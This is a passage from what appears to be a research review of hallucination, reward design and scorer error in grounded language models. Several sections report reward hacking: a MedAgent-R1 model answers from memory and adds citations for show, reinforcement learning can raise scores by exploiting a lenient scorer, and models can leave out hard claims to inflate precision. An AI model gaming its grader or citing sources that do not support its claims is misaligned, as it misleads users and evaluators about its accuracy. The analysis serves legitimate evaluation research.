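The prompt-only results offer some support for training data as an explanation. Qwen produced valid output 44%, 40% and 57% of the time, from smallest to largest model, and Llama 33%, 37% and 16%. Qwen may have seen more JSON, whether in pre-training or instruction tuning. But training on a thousand examples removed the difference in valid output, so that difference can't be the direct cause of a gap that appeared afterwards. Qwen's earlier training might also have taught it to match claims to cells, an ability that showed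 only after reinforcement learning. The *RSAT* results neither support that idea nor rule it out.

The amount of pre-training text poorly explains differences between model families. Meta trained Llama 3.2 on up to 9 trillion tokens, while Google trained Gemma 3 1B on 2 trillion. Yet on Vectara's old set of news articles, Llama 3.2 1B hallucinated about four times as often as Gemma 3 1B.

Training data may better explain why gains from size shrink within a model family. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined over 400 models and linked slowing gains to dense, repetitive training data and to a poor balance between model size and amount of training text. The paper studied general performance, so its findings may not hold for faithfulness.

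Meta also made the Llama models in different ways. According to its model card, reproduced in NVIDIA's *Model Information*, Meta used pruning and distillation for the 1B and 3B models. Pruning removes parts of a trained network to make a smaller one. In distillation, the smaller model learns to imitate larger teacher models, in this case Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. All four Gemma 3 models were also distilled.

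*RSAT*'s largest Llama is therefore one of the teachers of the two smaller ones. The step from 1B to 3B compares two models made by the same method, but the step from 3B to 8B compares a distilled model with one of its teachers. This second step understates the benefit of size if distillation made the 3B model better than ordinary training would have, and overstates it if pruning left lasting damage. The Gemma 3 models are more alike in how they were made.

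This mixture of methods matches the gap between families better than vocabulary does. Llama trailed Qwen at 1B and 3B, the two sizes Meta made by pruning, and caught up at 8B. Pruned models might respond less well to reinforcement learning, though no study described here tested this. Vectara's results are evidence against a general weakness in the pruned models, because Llama and Qwen were about level on news articles at 3B, and Qwen was further ahead at the larger size.

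The exact parameter counts change the earlier calculations slightly. Llama's small models have 1.23 and 3.21 billion parameters, so they are 1.4 doublings apart, not the 1.6 their names suggest. The gain per doubling still looks steady, at about 0.18 for both of Llama's steps. The smallest Llama is also closer in size to the smallest Qwen than it seemed, so size accounts for about 0.05 of the 0.367 gap between them, down from 0.09.

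### What models learn to be rewarded for

The strongest evidence about training methods comes from experiments that change the reward but keep the model the same. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) did this at two sizes, training Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B to answer medical questions by searching clinical guidelines, research abstracts and a database of medical facts. After searching, each model had to write a summary that cited a retrieved text for every claim, and then give its answer.

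Both models began with supervised fine-tuning on examples filtered for correct answers and supported claims. One version then went through reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers only. Another got a reward with what Chen and colleagues call a gate:

$$R = r_{\text{acc}} \cdot \mathbb{1}[r_{\text{faith}} > 0] + 0.2\,r_{\text{valid}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{faith}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{concise}}.$$

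The first term is 1 only if the answer is correct and the faithfulness score $r_{\text{faith}}$ is positive. An entailment scorer checks each claim against the texts it cites. If any claim scores 0.7 or less, $r_{\text{faith}}$ becomes −0.5, and the first term is 0 even for a correct answer. The other two terms reward relevant searches and penalise long series of searches. In *RSAT*, by contrast, a model could still earn credit for a correct answer when its citations were useless.

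| Size and training | Correct answers | Evidence score | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 69.6% | 65.1 | 16.5% |
| 7B, answers rewarded | 74.6% | 58.7 | 31.8% |
| 7B, gated reward | 75.1% | 82.6 | 4.7% |
| 14B, supervised fine-tuning | 73.5% | 66.8 | 15.2% |
| 14B, answers rewarded | 77.8% | 59.5 | 30.5% |
| 14B, gated reward | 78.4% | 85.1 | 4.3% |

The evidence score is an F1 that measures how well a model's claims match those that physicians thought the summary should contain, so it also reflects coverage. The last column is closer to faithfulness as defined here, and it counts claims with no citation as unsupported.

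Rewarding only correct answers lowered the evidence score by 6.4 points at 7B and 7.3 at 14B, and roughly doubled the share of unsupported claims. The gated reward more than reversed both losses without reducing accuracy. Changing the reward reduced unsupported claims by 26 to 27 points, compared with 0.4 to 1.3 points from doubling the model's size with the same training.

These scores are more trustworthy than *RSAT*'s because the model that judged the outputs, GPT-5.5, was not the one that provided the reward, a version of DeBERTa. Two physicians also checked 300 claims from the 7B models and rejected 29.9% of those from the version rewarded for answers, compared with 5.2% of those from the gated version. The overlap between the gated model's wording and the evidence was 0.34, compared with 0.31 after supervised fine-tuning, so copying does not explain its better results.

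Chen and colleagues also swapped the retrieved texts for texts about other questions. Accuracy fell by 16.6 points for the gated 7B model but by only 5.2 points for the one rewarded for answers. The second model had learned to answer mostly from memory and add citations for show. In one example, it recommended a suitable diabetes drug but claimed the drug cuts major cardiac events by 38%. The trial had found a 14% reduction in those events, and the 38% was for deaths from cardiovascular disease.

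Other versions of the same 7B model had rates between these extremes. Given retrieved passages and no further training, the model made unsupported claims 17.7% of the time. Self-RAG, which trains a model to assess whether passages are relevant and support its text, lowered this to 12.5%. Search-R1, which trains a model to search by rewarding correct answers, had a rate of 25.2%, though it was trained on general rather than medical questions.

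The families differed much less. With retrieved passages and no further training, Llama 3.1 8B had a rate of 20.5% and Gemma 2 9B 18.8%, close to Qwen's 17.7%. The order doesn't follow vocabulary size, since Gemma 2 has the largest vocabulary of the three, with 256,000 entries, but its rate falls in the middle. Gemma and Qwen, which split numbers into digits, did slightly better than Llama, but differences this small could have many causes.

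*MedAgent-R1* tests only two model sizes, 7B and 14B, both above the range where Qwen's scores changed most in *RSAT*, and the 14B model was trained with a lower learning rate. It provides strong evidence that the reward matters at these two sizes, but little evidence about how much size matters below 7B.

Released models are harder to learn from because developers rarely publish the effect of a single change. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* says that training examples encouraging "in-context attribution, hedging, and refusals" improved factuality scores without lowering others, but it gives no figures and doesn't separate the three behaviours. The improvement may come partly from hedging and refusals, since a model that hedges or refuses more often makes fewer claims that could be wrong.

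### Experiments that would separate the causes

Some of these explanations could be tested with little effort. Researchers could start by grouping *RSAT*'s existing test results by the row each question depends on. If digit splitting hurts Llama's performance, its deficit should be small for the first ten rows, where the tokenizers handle row numbers the same way, and larger for later rows.

They could then retrain the models with single letters as row labels, using tables short enough to allow it. This would put both families on equal terms. *RSAT*'s six models took 18.4 hours on one GPU, so repeating all six with five random seeds and two kinds of label would take about 184 hours. The same runs would show whether Llama 3B's excess citations were due to chance.

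Testing the effect of vocabulary size requires pre-training new models. A fair test would compare pairs of models trained on the same text with the same rule for splitting numbers, one with 128,000 vocabulary entries and the other with 151,000. Because the extra entries add parameters, the test should include one pair with identical networks outside the vocabulary and another with equal total parameters. To test the effect of the training data, researchers would keep the tokenizer and the amount of text fixed and replace some of the ordinary prose with tables and JSON. To test distillation, they could make three models of the same size from the same text: one trained in the ordinary way, one distilled, and one pruned and then distilled.

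The comparison would then need to give every model the same fine-tuning and reward, cover three or more sizes, and use a scorer that was not used in training. If vocabulary is the cause, the larger vocabulary should help at a fixed model size, whatever text the models were trained on. If the data is the cause, models trained on more tables should do better with either tokenizer. A difference between the three distillation models would show that the differences among Llama's scores at 1B, 3B and 8B can't be attributed to size alone.

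The models could be pre-trained on far less data than a commercial model. In their longest test, Tao and colleagues trained a 3B model on 127 billion tokens, about a seventieth of the 9 trillion that Llama 3.2 may have been trained on. Models with so little training might seldom cite the right cell, which would leave reinforcement learning with few successes to build on. A pilot with one such model would show whether the task is too hard for it.

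## How scoring methods can create or hide a ceiling

The *RSAT* scores had to flatten as they neared 1, whatever the models could do. Imperfect scorers can also lower the highest score a model can reach, hide real gains or create apparent gains that didn't happen.

### Steady progress on a bounded scale

The odds that a claim is supported are the share of supported claims divided by the share of unsupported ones. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, has no upper limit:

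$$\text{log-odds}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

In a hypothetical model family, the log-odds of the score rise by exactly 1 with each doubling of size. If the smallest model scores 0.50, the next four score 0.73, 0.88, 0.95 and 0.98. The gains are 0.23, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03, which looks like a plateau even though the log-odds are still rising at the same rate.

The table converts the faithfulness scores that Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy reported in *RSAT*, using the sizes in the models' names.

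| Step in size | Score | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B to 3B | 0.847 to 0.946 | 1.71 to 2.86 | 1.15 |
| Qwen 3B to 7B | 0.946 to 0.977 | 2.86 to 3.75 | 0.72 |
| Llama 1B to 3B | 0.480 to 0.735 | −0.08 to 1.02 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3B to 8B | 0.735 to 0.972 | 1.02 to 3.55 | 1.79 |

On the raw scale, Qwen's gain per doubling falls to a quarter of its earlier value. In log-odds it falls by only about a third. That drop is 0.43, with a standard error of up to 0.45, so with 500 test questions it could easily be chance. Llama's gain per doubling rises to more than twice its earlier value, an increase of over four standard errors. The evidence for diminishing returns in *RSAT* therefore depends heavily on the choice of scale.

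Log-odds have a weakness too, because they magnify small errors in scores near 1. If Qwen 7B's score were 0.967 instead of 0.977, its log-odds would be 0.37 lower, and its gain per doubling would fall from 0.72 to 0.42.

The better scale depends on what the user needs. The raw score is the right guide if a firm has a fixed number of tables to process and every unsupported step costs the same to correct. If the scores are treated as shares of supported steps, moving from Qwen 1.5B to 3B avoids 99 errors per 1,000 steps, while moving from 3B to 7B avoids only 31. The remaining error matters more when the firm can correct only a limited number of mistakes. If its staff can correct ten unsupported steps a day, they can keep up with about 185 steps a day from the 3B model and 435 from the 7B.

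### How scorer errors change the curve

These calculations assume that the scorer is right. Suppose it accepts a share $s$ of the supported claims and a share $a$ of the unsupported ones. If the true share of supported claims is $\theta$, the expected score is

$$p = s\theta + a(1-\theta) = a + (s-a)\,\theta.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies an equivalent formula to language models used as judges. If a scorer accepts 96% of supported claims and 10% of unsupported ones, the expected score is $0.10 + 0.86\,\theta$, where $\theta$ is the true share of supported claims.

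| True faithfulness | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.530 |
| 0.70 | 0.702 |
| 0.90 | 0.874 |
| 0.99 | 0.951 |
| 1.00 | 0.960 |

A perfect model scores 0.96 here, so a reader would think it gets one claim in 25 wrong. When a model's true score improves from 0.90 to 0.99, it makes nine tenths fewer errors, but its apparent error rate falls by only about three fifths, from 12.6% to 4.9%. Converting the scores to log-odds would not fix this, because the log-odds of the observed score also have a ceiling.

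The formula is linear, so a scorer with constant error rates lowers the ceiling but does not make scores level off any earlier. This scorer shrinks every gain by 14%. Scorer error can create or hide a plateau in the raw scores only if the error rates differ between small and large models.

A scorer's error rates could easily differ between small and large models. Suppose it accepts 96% of a small model's supported claims but only 90% of a larger model's, because the larger model rewords its source more freely, and it accepts 10% of unsupported claims from both. If true faithfulness rose from 0.90 in the small model to 0.96 in the large one, the score would fall from 0.874 to 0.868. Or suppose the scorer accepts 96% of supported claims from both models, but accepts 40% of the larger model's unsupported claims instead of 10% because they are more plausible. Two models with the same true faithfulness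 of 0.80 would then score 0.79 and 0.85.

Researchers can correct for scorer error if they know $s$ and $a$, by solving the formula for $\theta$:

$$\theta = \frac{p-a}{s-a}.$$

To estimate the two rates, people have to label some of the outputs the scorer has judged. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, it takes about 200 labels to get a confidence interval narrower than 0.1, and 0.1 is still three times the gap between Qwen 3B and 7B. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that researchers routinely report raw judge scores without a correction or a confidence interval.

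The correction can produce impossible rates when there are too few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) examined how often language models recommend items that are missing from a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the researchers had only three labelled examples of missing items, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. High scores make this worse. If 97.7% of Qwen 7B's steps really are supported, a sample of 100 will contain only about two or three unsupported ones, too few to estimate what share of them the scorer accepts.

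### Training against the scorer

Reinforcement learning can raise a score by increasing $\theta$, the true faithfulness, or by increasing $a$, the share of unsupported claims that the scorer accepts. Suppose a model writes several attempts at a question, each with an unsupported claim, and the scorer accepts one of those claims. The attempt containing it gets the highest grade, so training makes similar claims more likely. If faithfulness stayed at 0.70 while $a$ rose from 0.10 to 0.80, the score would increase from 0.70 to 0.91.

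A common safeguard is to penalise a model for drifting too far from its starting point. According to research cited in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, this fails when the reward is occasionally wrong by a very large amount.

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy used one scorer for both training and testing, but they give two reasons to trust their scores. First, faithfulness collapsed when they removed its reward, which they argue would not happen if the model were only gaming the scorer. But a model that had learned to game the scorer would also stop doing so without the reward. Second, answers improved along with faithfulness, by 0.09 in F1 on average. That improvement probably came from the reward for correct answers, because the models trained without the faithfulness reward gave about equally good answers.

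### How accurate the scorers are

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested scorers on hard cases. It used 75 articles from Vectara's old leaderboard, chosen because five popular hallucination detectors had disagreed about their summaries. Each article had summaries by ten models. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in the field, marked the unsupported parts and classed each as unwanted, benign (missing from the article but true or reasonable) or questionable.

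Bao and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty summaries that a detector catches and the share of good ones that it passes. Random guessing scores 50%. The best detector, GPT-4o checking each summary claim by claim, reached 62.3%. HHEM-2.1-Open, the classifier behind Vectara's old leaderboard, reached 52.0%. Nine of the 13 detectors made over 70% of their mistakes by passing unwanted hallucinations as consistent.

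Detectors do better on ordinary material. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* reports balanced accuracy of 64–77% for HHEM-2.1-Open on three other collections of summaries, and 80–85% for GPT-4o with its best prompt. The FaithBench figures also understate the accuracy of HHEM and GPT-4o in particular, because both were used in selecting the articles.

People also find these cases hard. FaithBench annotators sometimes agreed no more often than chance when they worked alone, but their agreement rose considerably after they discussed their differences.

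Their labels allow a small comparison of model sizes without an automatic scorer. Llama 3.1 8B had unwanted hallucinations in 53% of its summaries, and the 70B model in 48%. When all three categories are counted, the rates were 77% and 68%. With 75 summaries per model, each difference has a standard error of about 8 points, so the differences are too small to show whether the larger model is better on these articles.

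*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* also tested FaithJudge on FaithBench, giving the judge the other nine annotated summaries of the same article as examples. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%, compared with 63–69% for o3-mini with ordinary prompts. These figures exclude summaries labelled benign or questionable. Including them as faulty lowers FaithJudge's balanced accuracy to 77.6%.

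FaithJudge missed 74 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 consistent ones. In the formula above, that makes $a$ about 0.19 and $s$ about 0.87. A perfect model would appear to hallucinate in 13% of its summaries, and every measured difference between models would shrink by about a third. On the leaderboard's difficult articles, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 25% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 44%, a gap of 19 points. If the judge's error rates were the same there, the true gap would be about 29 points.

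The table compares FaithJudge's hallucination rates with those from HHEM. The HHEM rates come from Vectara's August 2025 table for its old set of short articles, and the rate for Qwen in the last column comes from a poster for *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*.

| Model | HHEM, short articles | FaithJudge, ordinary articles | FaithJudge, all four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
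| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.9% | 8.7% | 14.9% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 3.7% | 8.0% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.0% | 8.7% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.3% | – | 20.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | 14.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4% | 12.7% | 28.4% |

The two Llama models are 1.4 points apart under HHEM and 12 points apart under FaithJudge, so a study that relied on HHEM could report a plateau that FaithJudge would not show. The change of judge explains only part of this difference, since most of the 12-point gap comes from business descriptions, which the older HHEM test doesn't include. FaithJudge's material is also harder because it excludes sources whose earlier annotated responses contained no hallucinations.

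Better evidence for FaithJudge comes from the ten models that people had assessed. When all three categories of hallucination were counted, FaithJudge ranked six of the 45 pairs of models differently from the annotators, while the HHEM leaderboard ranked 16 differently. FaithJudge had an advantage because it evaluated the same articles as the annotators. It also needs annotated examples for every source, so people must annotate more examples before it can be used on new documents.

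Scorers for specialised texts have similar problems. *Faithful by Design* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.30 between an entailment score and human faithfulness ratings of 51 clinical trial summaries. The correlation was weakest for unsupported claims, which the score should detect.

Other scorers err in the opposite direction, by flagging too much. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The researchers rejected one judge because it labelled refusals and omissions as hallucinations. They also found that 43–64% of the flags from a purpose-built detector were wrong. To correct this, they had GPT-5 reread each flagged answer and count only contradictions and unsupported additions. Without that second pass, a model that declined to answer when it lacked evidence would have looked unfaithful.

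### Raising a score by leaving things out

Most faithfulness scores measure precision, the share of a model's claims that the evidence supports, but not coverage. A model can therefore raise its score by dropping the claims it is most likely to get wrong.

Santillana's Formula 1 test shows that similar precision can hide large differences in coverage. Grok 4.3's coverage was 0.46 in Portuguese and 0.84 in English, but its precision was almost the same in both languages (0.88 and 0.89). By F1 score, which combines precision and coverage, it ranked last in Portuguese but first in English among the models without special training. A content filter removed about a third of the English questions for Grok, so the comparison isn't exact.

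When Santillana told five models to state every fact that the data supported, their average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47, while precision rose or stayed the same for all five. Grok's coverage fell from 0.84 to 0.27 while its precision stayed at 0.88. The new prompt would have seemed harmless or even helpful if the models had been scored only on precision.

Measuring coverage doesn't reveal differences between models if the test is too easy. Santillana also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral 7B on explanations written from fixed templates. All three reached a precision of 0.994 and a coverage of about 0.97, so a study of these models would show a ceiling at 1B. As Santillana acknowledges, the models may have learned to copy the templates, which already list the important facts.

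The checker also ignores any kind of claim that isn't on its list. In one case, the data showed that a driver's teammate was protected but didn't include his name. A model identified the teammate as Verstappen, added a remark about the title fight, and still got a perfect score.

Refusing to answer has a similar effect to leaving out claims. Vectara calculates hallucination rates only from the articles a model summarises, and publishes the share it summarises as an answer rate. On the old articles, Phi-4 had a hallucination rate of 3.7% and an answer rate of 80.7%. Vectara had limited that set to articles that every model summarised, but presumably did so before Phi-4 was added. At those rates, Phi-4 would summarise 807 of 1,000 articles and hallucinate in about 30 of the summaries. If it also summarised the other 193 and hallucinated in a quarter of them, its hallucination rate would be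 7.8%.

However, refusals probably don't fully explain Phi-4's low rate. FaithJudge counts invalid responses as hallucinations, and Phi-4 still had the lowest rate in the table on ordinary articles.

The reward in *RSAT* also favoured saying less. In the earlier mountain example, dropping the second step, which compared the dates, would raise the faithfulness score from 0.6 to 0.9 and the parsimony score from 0.8 to 1 without changing the answer. But the explanation would no longer show why Mont Blanc was first.

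Average output length fell from about 250 tokens after supervised fine-tuning to between 71 and 211 after reinforcement learning, depending on the model, and some models gave only one step per answer. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy call this "learned conciseness", but say it could also be over-compression. They report that outputs shortened most in the 3B, 7B and 8B models. Part of the apparent benefit of size could therefore come from larger models learning to leave out difficult steps. Scoring whether the remaining steps are enough to reach the answer would test this.

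### Telling a limit of the model from a limit of the test

When scores stop rising with model size, four checks can help show whether the models have stopped improving. If scores still level off at about the same size after all four, the cause is more likely to be the models or their training.

1. **Use a harder dataset.** Keep the task and the prompt the same, and choose material on which even the best model makes plenty of errors. If the larger models pull ahead again, the first test was too easy. Vectara replaced its articles for this reason.

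2. **Use a second scorer.** It should have played no part in training and should preferably come from a different model family. Compare where the two curves flatten, since the scores themselves will probably differ. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, found that changing the judge shifted the faithfulness scores of four retrieval systems but kept their ranking. A further judge agreed only moderately with the first on individual answers, with a correlation of 0.44.

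3. **Have people label outputs from small and large models.** Estimate the scorer's error rates separately for each size, because a difference between them can bend the curve. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten outputs that people judge correct and ten that they judge incorrect, then labelling more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty. Annotators shouldn't see the scorer's verdict first. They did in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, which acknowledges that this may have swayed them.

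4. **Measure coverage.** Report the share of relevant facts that each model states, along with its refusals and the length of its answers. If precision is flat while coverage rises, the larger models are still getting better. If precision rises while coverage falls, the larger models may only be saying less. Failed measurements can also look like poor coverage. Santillana's software at one point recorded failed fact extractions as zeros, which briefly reversed the ranking of two models.
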